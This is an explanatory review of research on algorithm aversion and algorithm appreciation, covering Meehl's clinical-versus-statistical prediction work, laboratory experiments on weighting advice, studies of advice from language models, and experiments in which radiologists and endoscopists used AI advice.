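# Algorithm Aversion and Algorithm Appreciation Among Professional Decision-Makers

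## What algorithm aversion and appreciation mean and how they are measured

Doctors, judges, hiring managers and caseworkers increasingly make decisions with access to a computer's estimate, such as the chance that a patient has a disease, that a defendant will miss a court date or that an applicant will stay in the job. In most of these settings the estimate is only advice, which the professional can follow, partly follow or ignore. Researchers call a reluctance to take such advice *algorithm aversion* and the opposite tendency *algorithm appreciation*. They have found both, sometimes within a single paper.

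It matters when professionals follow algorithms, because a doctor can harm a patient either by ignoring a correct warning or by acting on a false one. The stakes are larger for senior officials. AI systems may become better advisers than anyone on a minister's staff, and forecasts such as the AI 2027 scenario depict political leaders relying on them heavily. Whether real officials would do so, and how quickly, depends on human behaviour as much as on the technology. The closest evidence comes from professionals who have already worked with weaker systems.

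### How the question arose

Research in this area began by comparing the accuracy of human and algorithmic predictions, and only later examined whose advice people follow. In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study of 3,000 parolees by the sociologist Burgess. For each parolee, Burgess counted how many of 21 facts, such as the type of crime, age and number of earlier offences, experts considered favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made forecasts. They were slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, know of no earlier comparison of this kind.

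Two studies from the 1940s, which Grove and Meehl also describe, suggest why a formula might predict better than a professional. Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that used two inputs, an aptitude score and the high-school record. The counsellors had both, plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. Their forecasts of first-year grades were as accurate as the equation's for women and less accurate for men. Wittman compared psychiatrists with a 30-item scale for predicting how schizophrenic patients would respond to electroshock. The scale correctly identified 90% of the 56 patients who went into remission, and the psychiatrists 52%. Of the 139 who did not improve, the scale identified 85% and the psychiatrists 49%. Many items on the scale were psychiatric impressions, some vague, so more objective data can't explain the gap.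 The scale more likely did better because it combined the impressions in the same way every time.

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, gathered the studies then available, about 20 of them, in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. "Clinical" there means that a person weighs up the facts in the head. "Statistical" or "mechanical" covers any fixed procedure, from a tally to a computer program, that gives the same output for the same input. In every study the procedure did as well as the professionals or better. (Meehl had scored one study for the clinicians; a later correction made it a tie.)

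Grove then searched for every English-language study since the 1920s that compared human and mechanical predictions of health or human behaviour, and found 136. Grove and Meehl counted one method as better only if its advantage was roughly equivalent to the difference between 50% and 60% correct. By that criterion, the mechanical method was better in 64 studies, the clinicians were better in 8, and 64 were ties. Grove, Zald and colleagues published the full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, in 2000. They estimated that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the analysis.

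It is more accurate to say that experts rarely beat formulas than that formulas beat experts, since nearly half the studies were ties. Grove and Meehl, who openly favor formulas, would count the ties for the formula because it costs less, but that is an argument about budgets, not accuracy. In most of the studies, the clinicians had all the information the formula used and more, and in none did the formula have more. Professional training and experience made little difference to how well the clinicians did. These findings concern tasks that recur hundreds of times and have outcomes someone can check, such as parole, diagnosis or course grades, unlike most cabinet decisions.

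Grove and Meehl recall that Meehl's book caused considerable anxiety among clinicians. Four decades later, most professionals still relied on informal judgment. Some clinicians objected that group studies told them nothing about their own skill. Grove and Meehl answer that if only one or two clinicians in a hundred beat the formula, a clinician needs a track record before claiming to be one of them. Others argued that group statistics have no bearing on a unique patient. Grove and Meehl compare this to a physician who recommends an operation but refuses to say how often it works because each patient is unique. A milder objection was that sensible people use both methods, but a dental school has to choose between them when the formula favours an applicant and the admissions committee does not.

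That last answer holds for yes-or-no decisions but is weaker for numerical estimates, where a person can move part of the way towards the formula's estimate. Much of the later research measures how far people move.

The disbelief of the 1950s is also poor evidence about how people treat advice. A psychologist who rejects a general finding about formulas may still change a diagnosis because of a patient's score. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that stories about hostile clinicians became received wisdom decades before anyone tested whether people distrust algorithms, and that the tests found evidence both for and against distrust.

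### The terms

Algorithm aversion is not always a mistake. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024), written with public agencies in mind, finds that the term is used for different situations. Sometimes people prefer a human forecaster even though the algorithm has the better record. This looks like an error, though there may be a good reason for it in the particular case. Sometimes nobody knows which is better, so nobody can say whether the preference is an error. And sometimes the human forecaster has the better record, and people are right to prefer that person.

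The term *algorithm aversion* is most useful when defined narrowly, as giving an algorithm's advice less weight than human judgment that is equally good or worse, whether one's own or someone else's. A doctor who ignores a bad algorithm does not show aversion. *Algorithm appreciation* means giving the same advice more weight when it seems to come from an algorithm than when it seems to come from a person. Sunstein and Gaffe note that appreciation can be as mistaken as aversion.

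*Automation bias* means following an automated recommendation that is wrong, or missing a problem because the system raised no alert. A radiologist shows automation bias by ordering a biopsy of healthy tissue because the software marked it, or by overlooking a tumour because the software left the image unmarked. The same person can show both automation bias and aversion, as when a nurse dismisses most of a monitor's alarms but never looks for trouble while the monitor is silent.

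The ideal is *calibrated reliance*, which means following advice when it is likely to be right and rejecting it when it is likely to be wrong. An official who accepts seven recommendations in ten may be judging each on its merits, or may be accepting those that fit their existing views, which researchers call *selective adherence*. Researchers cannot distinguish the two by counting *overrides*, the recorded decisions that depart from the algorithm's recommendation, unless they also know which recommendations were right.

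### The choice of comparison

A finding that analysts resisted an algorithm's forecasts could rest on any of three comparisons, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same people.

The study may have compared the algorithm with the analysts' own judgment. Managers often have to choose between the two. But people discount nearly all advice, including advice from other people, and Logg and colleagues cite research that attributes this to egocentrism and overconfidence. Analysts who stick to their own forecasts may distrust the algorithm, or they may just overrate their own judgment.

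Comparing an algorithm with another human adviser removes the effect of self-regard, provided the two give equally good advice, which they often don't. If patients follow a doctor's recommendation more often than a computer's, that may be bias or good sense, because, as Logg and colleagues observe, there is no clear standard for how much weight a single expert deserves. They therefore gave all participants the same number and changed only whether it was labeled as human or algorithmic advice. An average of many people's guesses can truthfully carry either label, since averaging is a simple algorithm.

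The comparison most directly relevant to outcomes is between the weight people give to advice and the weight that would have made them most accurate. The other two comparisons don't show whether people gave the advice the best weight. Analysts who move 40% of the way towards a forecast when they think it comes from an algorithm, but 30% when they think it comes from a colleague, show algorithm appreciation. If moving 90% of the way would have been best, they also miss a good part of the accuracy they could have gained from the algorithm. They might well keep their own forecast if they had to choose between it and the algorithm's.

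### Estimate, advice, revision

Those percentages come from a simple procedure. A participant makes an estimate, receives advice and then makes a final estimate, often with a payment for accuracy. Psychologists call this the judge–advisor system, where "judge" is their word for whoever decides and has nothing to do with courts. Because the experimenter has the first estimate on record, the effect of the advice is visible as a distance. The usual measure is *weight on advice*:

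$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{revised estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Say an official puts the chance that a ceasefire will hold at 40%. An adviser says 70%, and the official revises to 49%. The official has moved 9 points out of a possible 30, so the weight given to the advice is 0.30. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it. People typically move 30% to 35% of the way towards advice, according to the studies that Logg and colleagues cite.

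Weight on advice is a finer measure than a choice between two forecasts. It also shows whether participants acted on the advice, because it uses their final estimates, made with money at stake. Participants can endorse an adviser and then not act on the advice, since people sometimes keep to an intuition while admitting that another answer is more likely to be correct.

The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and it is very sensitive to small shifts when the two are close. With a first estimate of 68% and advice of 70%, a shift of one percentage point counts as 0.50. Some people move away from the advice or overshoot it, and Logg and colleagues reset such cases to 0 or 1. Averages can also hide differences between people. A mean of 0.30 may describe a group in which everyone moves 30% of the way to the advice, or one in which three people in ten adopt the advice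 fully and the other seven ignore it. The measure also requires a numerical estimate, so for a yes-or-no decision such as whether to grant bail, researchers have to count how often people follow the recommendation.

### How much weight advice deserves

Whether 0.30 is too little depends on how accurate the two parties are. Let $s_o$ be the standard deviation of the decision-maker's own errors and $s_a$ that of the adviser's. Assume that neither errs consistently in one direction and that the errors are independent, so that one party's mistake on a case gives no hint of the other's. A final estimate that puts weight $w$ on the advice then has an error variance of $(1-w)^2 s_o^2 + w^2 s_a^2$, and this is smallest when

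$$w = \frac{s_o^2}{s_o^2 + s_a^2}$$

If the decision-maker and the adviser are equally accurate, the best weight on the advice is 0.5, which is why researchers expect a sensible person to average their own estimate with that of a randomly chosen peer. If the decision-maker's typical error is 20 percentage points and the adviser's is 5, the best weight is 400/425, or 0.94. The table shows the typical error of the final estimate (its standard deviation, in percentage points) for a decision-maker whose own typical error is 20.

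| Weight on advice | Adviser's typical error is 20 | Adviser's typical error is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.30 | 15.2 | 14.1 |
| 0.50 | 14.1 | 10.3 |
| 0.94 | 18.8 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 20.0 | 5.0 |

When an adviser is only as accurate as the person being advised, giving the advice a weight of 0.30 adds about one point of error compared with the best weight. When the adviser is much more accurate, the same weight adds about nine points, for an error of 14 where 5 was possible. Copying the more accurate adviser adds almost no error. A weight of 0.30 would be best only if the adviser's typical error were about one and a half times the person's own.

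People rarely know these error sizes, so they can give an algorithm too little weight without disliking algorithms. An official who believes that both they and the algorithm have a typical error of 10 points will reasonably choose a weight of 0.5. If the true errors are 20 points for the official and 5 for the algorithm, the official's final estimate will have about twice the error it would have had with the best weight.

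Errors are often not independent. If the official and the adviser both rely on the same faulty intelligence report, they will tend to be wrong together. With a correlation $r$ between their errors, the best weight becomes

$$w = \frac{s_o^2 - r s_o s_a}{s_o^2 + s_a^2 - 2 r s_o s_a}$$

When the two parties are equally accurate, the best weight is still 0.5, but averaging helps less. With typical errors of 20 points and a correlation of 0.5, the combined error is 17.3 points, compared with 14.1 if the errors were uncorrelated. If the official's typical error is 20 points and the algorithm's is 5, a correlation of only 0.25 is enough to make the best weight on the algorithm exactly 1. The official's estimate then adds no information, and agreement between the two gives little reassurance.

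*Private information*, meaning relevant facts that the decision-maker has and the algorithm lacks, usually lowers the best weight on the advice by contrast. Suppose the official has just learned in a phone call that one side's commander has ordered an attack. This makes the official's error on this case smaller than usual. If it falls from 20 points to 5, the same as the adviser's, the best weight drops from 0.94 to 0.5. If the call settles the matter, the advice deserves almost no weight. An official who can pass the fact on and ask for a new estimate has much less reason to depart from the advice.

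Having extra facts doesn't mean a professional uses them well. The clinicians in the studies that Grove and Meehl reviewed usually had such private information, yet they seldom outperformed the algorithms. For a yes-or-no decision, the test is whether the professional is right more often than the algorithm in the cases where the professional overrides it. Grove and Meehl think a clinic can check a formula cheaply by having a trainee or clerk tally hits and misses over a few hundred cases. A foreign ministry would need a long time to accumulate a few hundred ceasefire forecasts for the same check.

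## Laboratory experiments with the general public

In the experiments that gave algorithm aversion its name, seeing a formula's hits and misses made people less willing to use it, even though it outperformed human forecasters. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people at a university laboratory, mostly in their early twenties, to act as an MBA admissions officer. Participants read facts about real past applicants, such as test scores, essay quality and work experience, and forecast how well each had done as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same facts.

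Three groups of 90 people first completed 15 practice cases and learned the true result after each. One group saw only the model's forecasts, another made its own forecasts without seeing the model's, and the third saw both side by side. A fourth group, of 91, skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students. The bonus was $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the true result. The choice applied to all ten students, so nobody could switch between the two sets of forecasts or blend them.

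The model's forecasts were better than the participants', though not very good. On the paid forecasts, the model was off by 22 percentiles on average and the participants by 27. Betting on the model would have earned a participant $1.78 on average, against $1.38 for betting on themselves. Yet people who had watched the model perform, even those who had seen it beat them, were much less likely to bet on it than those who had not watched it.

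Dietvorst and colleagues then asked online workers to rank US states by their number of departing airline passengers, a task on which the participants' errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. The first version had 410 participants and a repeat had 1,036, and in both, people who had seen the model's results chose it less often. The researchers ran the repeat because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results. Among those who had seen the model perform better, the drop was statistically significant only in the repeat. Another experiment returned to the laboratory and the MBA task, with 354 people choosing between the model and a stranger's forecasts. Those who had seen the model's results again chose it less often.

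The effect of seeing the model perform was sometimes modest. In the large airline study, some participants thought the model was more likely than they were to get a state exactly right. Of these, 63% bet on the model if they had not seen it perform, and 55% if they had.

In the 2015 experiments, people who had seen no results were not averse to the model. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) write in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that most participants in their earlier work chose the algorithm when they knew nothing about its performance. Logg and colleagues interpret the same data as showing either a preference for the algorithm or indifference, depending on the study. They also quote later papers that cite the 2015 experiments as proof of a general distrust of algorithms, which the experiments did not find.

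### Identical advice under different labels

Logg and colleagues studied how people respond to advice before they have seen the algorithm succeed or fail. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph. All then received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. Half read that it was the average estimate of earlier participants, and half that an algorithm had calculated it from such estimates. On average, participants moved their guesses 45% of the way toward the advice when it was attributed to the algorithm and 30% when it was attributed to people. Further experiments changed the task and the human source.

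| What participants estimated | Human source on the label | Weight, algorithm label | Weight, human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's weight from a photograph (202 people) | Average of earlier participants | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Next chart position of pop songs (215 people) | Average of 275 participants | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How a stranger would rate a possible date (286 people) | 48 earlier participants | 0.38 | 0.26 |
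| A person's weight, university sample (102 people) | One other participant | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The difference is similar in every row, and it surprised specialists. Logg and colleagues described the dating experiment to 119 researchers, recruited largely through a mailing list for the study of judgment and decision-making, and offered them a chance to win $100 for accurate predictions. On average, the researchers predicted that participants would give advice labeled as human 0.14 more weight than advice labeled as algorithmic, but participants gave it less.

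The human advisers in these experiments were other members of the public. Someone who trusts "an algorithm" over 48 anonymous strangers may be guessing, reasonably, that whoever built the algorithm knew what they were doing. This preference doesn't show that the same person would trust an algorithm over a doctor or an experienced diplomat.

Logg and colleagues also let 52 participants choose whose advice on the photograph they would see, and 39 picked the algorithm over another participant. A larger experiment with 403 people used the airline task from Dietvorst and colleagues. Before seeing any forecast, participants chose whose estimate would determine their bonus. Of those choosing between the algorithm and another participant, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% of those choosing between the algorithm and themselves. Confidence in the algorithm was almost the same in both groups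 (3.80 and 3.72 on a five-point scale), but people rated their own forecasts at 2.86 and another participant's at 2.53. The difference in choices therefore seems to reflect people's higher opinion of their own forecasts rather than a lower opinion of the algorithm.

In a follow-up with 671 people, the human advice came from one randomly chosen person, while the algorithm's advice drew on the estimates of 314 people. Participants gave the algorithm's advice more weight than the person's (0.34 versus 0.24), but they fell further short of the weight Logg and colleagues considered ideal, which was close to 1 for the algorithm and 0.5 for the person.

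### How the two sets of findings fit together

The two papers seem to contradict each other mainly because of their titles. Both found that people are willing to use an algorithm when they know nothing about its record. Only Dietvorst and colleagues then showed people the algorithm's mistakes. Another difference is that most of the aversion experiments compared the algorithm with the participant's own judgment, while most of the appreciation experiments compared it with someone else's.

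Logg and colleagues reused the airline task's condition in which participants had seen no results, which allows a direct comparison with the original study. On their reading, people in the original study were indifferent between the model and their own judgment, whereas two-thirds of the new sample chose the model. The starting level of trust evidently varies between samples, so a figure such as 66% can't be assumed to hold in a ministry. The fall in trust after people see errors is better established, since it appeared in all four studies that varied what participants saw.

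However, Logg and colleagues cite contrary evidence from experiments by Dijkstra in the late 1990s. People agreed more with an argument when it came from an "expert system", a program that imitates a specialist, than when it came from a person. They still preferred the program after seeing it err.

How much the fall matters in practice depends on whether people see the errors. An admissions office can check its predictions against students' grades within a year or two. Logg and colleagues point out that the outcome of a geopolitical or climate forecast may not be known for years or decades, and that an employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have done. Their experiments gave participants no feedback, so they resemble these cases more closely than experiments that reveal errors do.

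### Explanations for aversion

Sunstein and Gaffe list causes that researchers have proposed for algorithm aversion. People may want agency, feel moral or emotional unease, believe that human experts know things an algorithm can't, not know why algorithms perform well, or forgive human errors more readily than algorithmic ones. The experiments support some of these explanations better than others.

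Dietvorst and colleagues favour the explanation that people react more harshly to a machine's error than to a human's. They compare it to a driver who excuses his own bad choice of route but stops trusting the GPS after it makes the same mistake. Their confidence ratings are consistent with this. In the first MBA study, people who had not seen the model perform rated their confidence in it at 3.0 to 3.2 out of 5, and those who had seen it at 2.5 to 2.6. Confidence in their own forecasts stayed between 2.5 and 2.7 whatever they had seen. In all four studies that varied whose forecasts participants saw, seeing the model perform lowered confidence in it. Confidence in the human fell after participants saw the human perform in only one of those studies.

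Answers to the more specific questions in the same studies were less lopsided. In the large airline study, people with no practice expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to rank 17, while the true figures were 6 and 2. People who had watched the model expected 15 from it, and people who had tried the task expected 8 from themselves. Both expectations were about half those of people with no practice, so participants did notice their own mistakes.

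Much of the drop in confidence in the model also corrected an overestimate. The bonuses in the first MBA study imply that about 18% of the model's forecasts were within 5 percentiles of the true value. People without practice guessed 47%, and those who had seen only the model's forecasts guessed 28%, which was still too high. Those who had seen both the model's forecasts and their own guessed, on average, 37% for the model and 32% for themselves, yet they tended to bet on their own forecasts. Across the studies, most people who were equally confident in both chose the human forecasts. People seem to have erred less in what they believed about the model than in how much better they needed it to be before they would rely on it.

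It is unknown how much more accurate than humans a model must be before people will choose it. Dietvorst and colleagues presume that a large enough advantage would persuade people, since nobody would abandon a model that was always right. But in their studies, the humans' error was never more than about twice the model's.

**Overconfidence.** The gap between 88% and 66% in the experiment by Logg and colleagues is good evidence that self-regard plays a part. Dietvorst and colleagues found further evidence by varying the payment rule among 206 people who had all seen both sets of forecasts. Some earned their bonus for coming within 20 percentiles of the truth, which is much easier than coming within 5. They were more confident in their own forecasts than people under stricter rules (3.20 against 2.67), but no more confident in the model's, and they chose the model less often. People may therefore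 be more inclined to rely on their own forecasts when a task feels easy, even though the easier target helps the model too. Overconfidence can't explain why people also turned from the model to a stranger's forecasts.

Dietvorst and colleagues (2016) found that people were more willing to use a model if they could change its forecasts. Participants forecast high-school students' percentiles on a mathematics test and were told that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. In a laboratory study of 288 people, 32% chose the model if they had to use its forecasts unchanged, 76% if they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% if they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

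A second experiment, with 816 online workers, tested how much control people needed in order to choose the model. When they could not adjust its forecasts, 47% chose it. The share was 71% when they could adjust forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 71% with a limit of 5 and 68% with a limit of 2. A shift of 2 percentiles hardly matters when the typical error is 17.5, so people seem to want some control over the forecast but not need much. They also adjusted forecasts by less than they were allowed to, and those with a limit of 2 moved them by 1.3 on average.

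The preference persisted after people received feedback. In a third experiment, 818 people made ten forecasts with a fixed or an adjustable model, learned how far off the forecasts had been and chose a method for ten more. More than 80% in every group kept using the model in some form. Of those who had been able to adjust it, 30% chose to use its forecasts unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not. The researchers acknowledge that part of this difference may arise because the second group had not made forecasts of their own and so had not seen their own errors.

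In the second round, people who chose to adjust the model's forecasts without a limit were less accurate than those who chose to adjust them by at most 10 percentiles. Their forecasts were off by 20.3 percentiles on average, compared with 17.9 for those with the limit, who did about as well as people who used the model's forecasts unchanged. People who relied on their own forecasts were off by 24.5. Because people chose their own methods, some of these differences may come from differences between the people who chose each method.

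People also want control over forecasts made by other people. In a supplementary experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues offered about 2,000 people forecasts from either an algorithm or an earlier participant, and told them in both cases that the average error was 17.5 percentiles. Letting people adjust the forecasts by 5 percentiles raised the share choosing the algorithm from 46% to 69%, and the share choosing the person from 21% to 41%. When no adjustment was allowed, people were about twice as likely to choose the algorithm as the person, despite the same stated error. They knew that both were imperfect, which suggests that reading an average error affects people differently from seeing the errors one by one.

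People may rely less on algorithms for tasks they believe are subjective, such as judging a joke or a person, than for arithmetic. Logg and colleagues cite studies in which people relied on friends more than on recommendation software for books, films and jokes. Yet in their own experiments, labelling advice as algorithmic increased people's reliance on it as much for pop songs as for body weight, and nearly as much for romantic attraction. In the song and attraction tasks, people predicted other people's tastes, so their answers could be right or wrong. Someone choosing a film for themselves has more reason to think that a friend knows something the software doesn't.

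Ratings from the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that the subject of the forecast matters more than whether it involves taste. When the forecasts were about MBA students, participants thought humans were better than the model at detecting exceptions and treating each case individually, but they saw no such advantage when the forecasts were about US states. In both tasks, they thought the model weighed information more consistently and humans were better at learning from mistakes. The belief that algorithms can't learn was reasonable for a fixed statistical formula, but it poorly describes systems that their makers retrain.

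Believing that one can spot exceptions is close to believing that one has private information. Participants in the experiments with statistical models had no private information, because the models used the same facts that they saw. Anyone who rejected the model could therefore beat it only by interpreting those facts better, and on average participants did worse. Professionals often know facts that an algorithm lacks, and Dietvorst and colleagues cite research in which large adjustments sometimes improved accuracy when the forecaster had important facts of this kind. An experiment that removes such facts makes rejecting the algorithm look less reasonable than it would be in many offices, and it can't show whether people can tell a useful extra fact from a useless one.

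### Advice from language models

The algorithms in these experiments gave a number without reasons. A language model can give reasons for its advice, and people can ask it questions that have no measurable right answer. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) used 20 moral dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* advice column written by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They compared his replies with replies from GPT-4, a 2023 model, which they had given one of his replies as an example so that style would not decide the comparison.

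In a pilot study, people who didn't know which reply came from GPT-4 preferred it in 57% of comparisons. A small panel of academics and clergy with expertise in ethics chose GPT-4's reply 55.5% of the time, and MBA students chose it 51.3% of the time. Neither result was clearly different from an even split.

The analysis of the main experiment covered 642 of the 658 people recruited online. Each considered five dilemmas. One group saw only the dilemmas and said whether, in the letter-writer's place, they would prefer advice from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI in 27.4% of cases. A second group read a reply from a human expert and one from an AI, with the sources named, and judged the AI's more useful in 46.8% of cases. A third group read the same replies without being told the sources and chose the AI's in 53.7% of cases.

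Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that part of the rise from 27.4% to 46.8% may come from a change in the question, from whose advice people would want to which of two texts was more useful. The second and third groups differed only in the names, and the AI label lowered preference for the AI reply by about seven percentage points. Meincke and colleagues also describe the 46.3% who preferred the human reply without knowing its source as showing remaining algorithm aversion. Under the narrow definition they show none, because they didn't know which reply came from AI.

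The same label that helped the algorithm in the experiments by Logg and colleagues hurt it here. The moral subject may explain the difference, but so may the human adviser, who was an expert this time instead of a group of strangers. These experiments cannot separate the two explanations. The comparison with an expert is more relevant to an official who already has expert staff, and it is less favourable to the algorithm.

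The 27.4% also comes from a hypothetical question, since nobody in that group had the problem, received advice or had to act on it. In an older medical study that Logg and colleagues mention, people who imagined themselves as patients followed a doctor's recommendation for an operation more often than a computer's. In Logg and colleagues' own experiments, people received real advice, usually with a chance of a prize for accuracy, and tended to favour the algorithm. Imagined choices may exaggerate aversion, but they can't be its only source, because Dietvorst and colleagues found it among people with real money at stake.

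Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had participants make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that gave advice on either all of them or only some. The researchers told participants that the AI would advise selectively, but they chose the decisions without advice at random and kept the quality of the advice equal, so the selective AI had no real advantage. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of the AI's advice when it sometimes gave none, while those who considered themselves less knowledgeable tended to accept less.

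Self-described experts whose AI advised them on every decision accepted less and less of its advice as the decisions went on. Visible errors can't explain this decline, because the advice was always sound and participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute it to the effort of repeatedly comparing one's own view with another's, which an AI that is sometimes silent relieves. This explanation is plausible but less certain than the effect itself, because participants were randomly assigned to the selective AI but not to feeling burdened.

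### From the public to professionals

Surveys suggest that professionals often don't use algorithms. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a survey of 183 clinical psychologists in which 31% used algorithms in their predictions, and another of 149 professional forecasters in which many used no algorithms or gave them too little weight. But a psychologist might work without a formula because the clinic has none or a superior forbids it. Experiments can rule out such reasons, but almost all of them so far have not included professionals.

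Students and online workers have no expertise or reputation in airline traffic to defend. If overconfidence causes part of the aversion, people with years of training could be more averse. In a later experiment, Logg and colleagues found that national security professionals gave less weight to advice than the public did, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. But experience could also reduce aversion by teaching people where their own judgment fails.

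Professionals also answer to other people. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research showing that people judge a professional more harshly for consulting an algorithm than for consulting another person. A doctor who expects this has a reason to avoid the software even if they trust it. In other workplaces, professionals may feel pressure to follow the algorithm, for example where a manager has to justify each override in writing. Laboratory participants who pick the wrong forecaster lose a few dollars but don't have to explain their choice to anyone.

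Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments saw at most 15 results before choosing and finished within an hour, whereas a radiologist or bail judge may see thousands of cases with the same tool. Dietvorst and colleagues write that a study of professional forecasters would be especially informative.

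## Experiments with clinicians

Researchers have used three main kinds of experiment to test how clinicians use AI advice. In some, the same clinicians judge cases with and without the AI, which shows whether the advice improves their decisions and how much it changes them. Others follow Logg and colleagues in labelling the same advice as coming from either an algorithm or a person, which isolates the reaction to the source. A third kind includes deliberately wrong advice to measure how often clinicians reject it, but doesn't show how often a real system would be wrong.

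### Reading cases with and without AI

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. The radiologists judged chest X-rays from 324 past patients, giving the probability of each finding and saying whether the patient needed follow-up. They saw either the X-ray alone or the X-ray with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI used only the image, so the history gave the radiologists information that the AI lacked. Accuracy was measured as agreement with a panel of five experienced chest specialists.

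The AI was an image classifier from 2019. Given one patient with a finding and one without, it assigned the higher probability to the patient with the finding 85% of the time, which made it more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of its estimates with a radiologist's would have reached 88%. Yet access to the AI did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy, while access to the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

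When the radiologists could see the AI's probabilities, they moved their own estimates closer to them, shrinking the average gap by 18%. This helped when the AI gave a finding a probability near zero but did harm when the probability was intermediate, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

Agarwal and colleagues investigated why by comparing radiologists' estimates for the same patients with and without the AI. They used log-odds, a scale on which independent pieces of evidence simply add up, and fitted this equation:

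$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b\,E + d\,\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Here $q$ is the radiologist's probability without the AI and $p$ is the probability with it. $E$ is the evidence in the AI's estimate, meaning the logarithm of how much likelier that estimate is for a patient with the finding than for one without. Someone who combined the two perfectly would have $b = d = 1$, with $E$ counting only what the AI adds to the radiologist's own reading. In the version that fitted best, $b$ was 0.26 and $d$ was 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence far less weight than their own. (These weights are not on the same scale as the weight on advice in the laboratory studies.)

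Giving the AI too little weight can't by itself explain the lack of improvement, because even a small move in the right direction brings a person closer to the right answer. The radiologists also treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose 20% of patients have a condition, a radiologist puts one patient's chance at 10%, and the AI says 40%. Taken alone, 40% is evidence for the condition, and the fitted weights would move the radiologist up to about 16%. But the AI's estimate may reflect a shadow that the radiologist has already examined and dismissed, in which case it adds nothing. If the AI usually gives patients with the condition a much higher score than 40%, the radiologist should even go below 10%. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that treating the two readings as independent moves radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5%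 of assessments. In those assessments, access to the AI made the radiologists less accurate.

Under the narrow definition, most of these radiologists showed algorithm aversion because they gave the AI little weight, but they didn't seem hostile to it. In a closing survey, only 16% thought the AI inaccurate and 13% thought it unlikely to help in practice. Paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, a hospital would do better to give most cases to either the AI or an unassisted radiologist than to a radiologist who sees the AI's estimate.

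Endoscopists also performed worse than their AI in a study of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) analysed how 22 endoscopists judged 96 videos with and without a system called Verit-AI. Pathologists had confirmed each diagnosis from tissue, a firmer standard than a panel's opinion. In 165 of 1,034 decisions (16%), the endoscopist's final diagnosis was wrong although the AI's was right.

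Roser and colleagues attribute these 165 decisions to algorithm aversion. In 154 of them, the endoscopist had made the same wrong diagnosis without the AI. In the other 11, the endoscopist had been right without the AI and switched to a wrong diagnosis with it, even though the AI agreed with the original one. Distrust of the AI is an odd explanation for those 11, since watching a difficult video a second time can change a person's mind anyway.

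| Diagnosis without AI | AI's indication | What the endoscopist did with AI | Non-experts (18) | Experts (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Changed to the right diagnosis | 70 of 183 (38%) | 16 of 57 (28%) |
| Right | Wrong | Changed to the wrong diagnosis | 15 of 52 (29%) | 5 of 18 (28%) |
| Right | Right | Changed to the wrong diagnosis | 6 of 457 (1%) | 5 of 183 (3%) |

Experts were less likely to let the AI correct them but no better at resisting it when it was wrong. With only four experts, the study only suggests that this is true of experts in general. When interviewers asked why they had disregarded the AI, endoscopists often could say only that it "did not feel right".

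The endoscopists were right in 69% of these decisions without the AI and 74% with it. Roser and colleagues suggest that always following the AI would have corrected about 16% more cases. That figure doesn't subtract the 55 decisions in which the endoscopist was right and the AI was wrong. After this correction, always following the AI would have been right in 85% of decisions, about 11 percentage points above the endoscopists' 74% with it.

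### The same advice under two labels

Unlike these two studies, *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared how clinicians responded to advice labelled as coming from an AI or from a human colleague. The participants were 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine. Each looked at eight chest X-rays, with a short case description and a suggested diagnosis for each. Human experts had prepared all the suggestions, but some participants read that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Six of the eight suggestions were accurate.

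Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when it carried the AI label, while the other physicians rated it about the same whichever label it carried. But the label made no significant difference to the accuracy of either group's diagnoses, so the radiologists evidently followed advice that they had rated lower. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect decisions, or that the ratings didn't reflect what the radiologists really thought. Either way, what doctors say about an AI is a poor guide to whether they will follow its advice.

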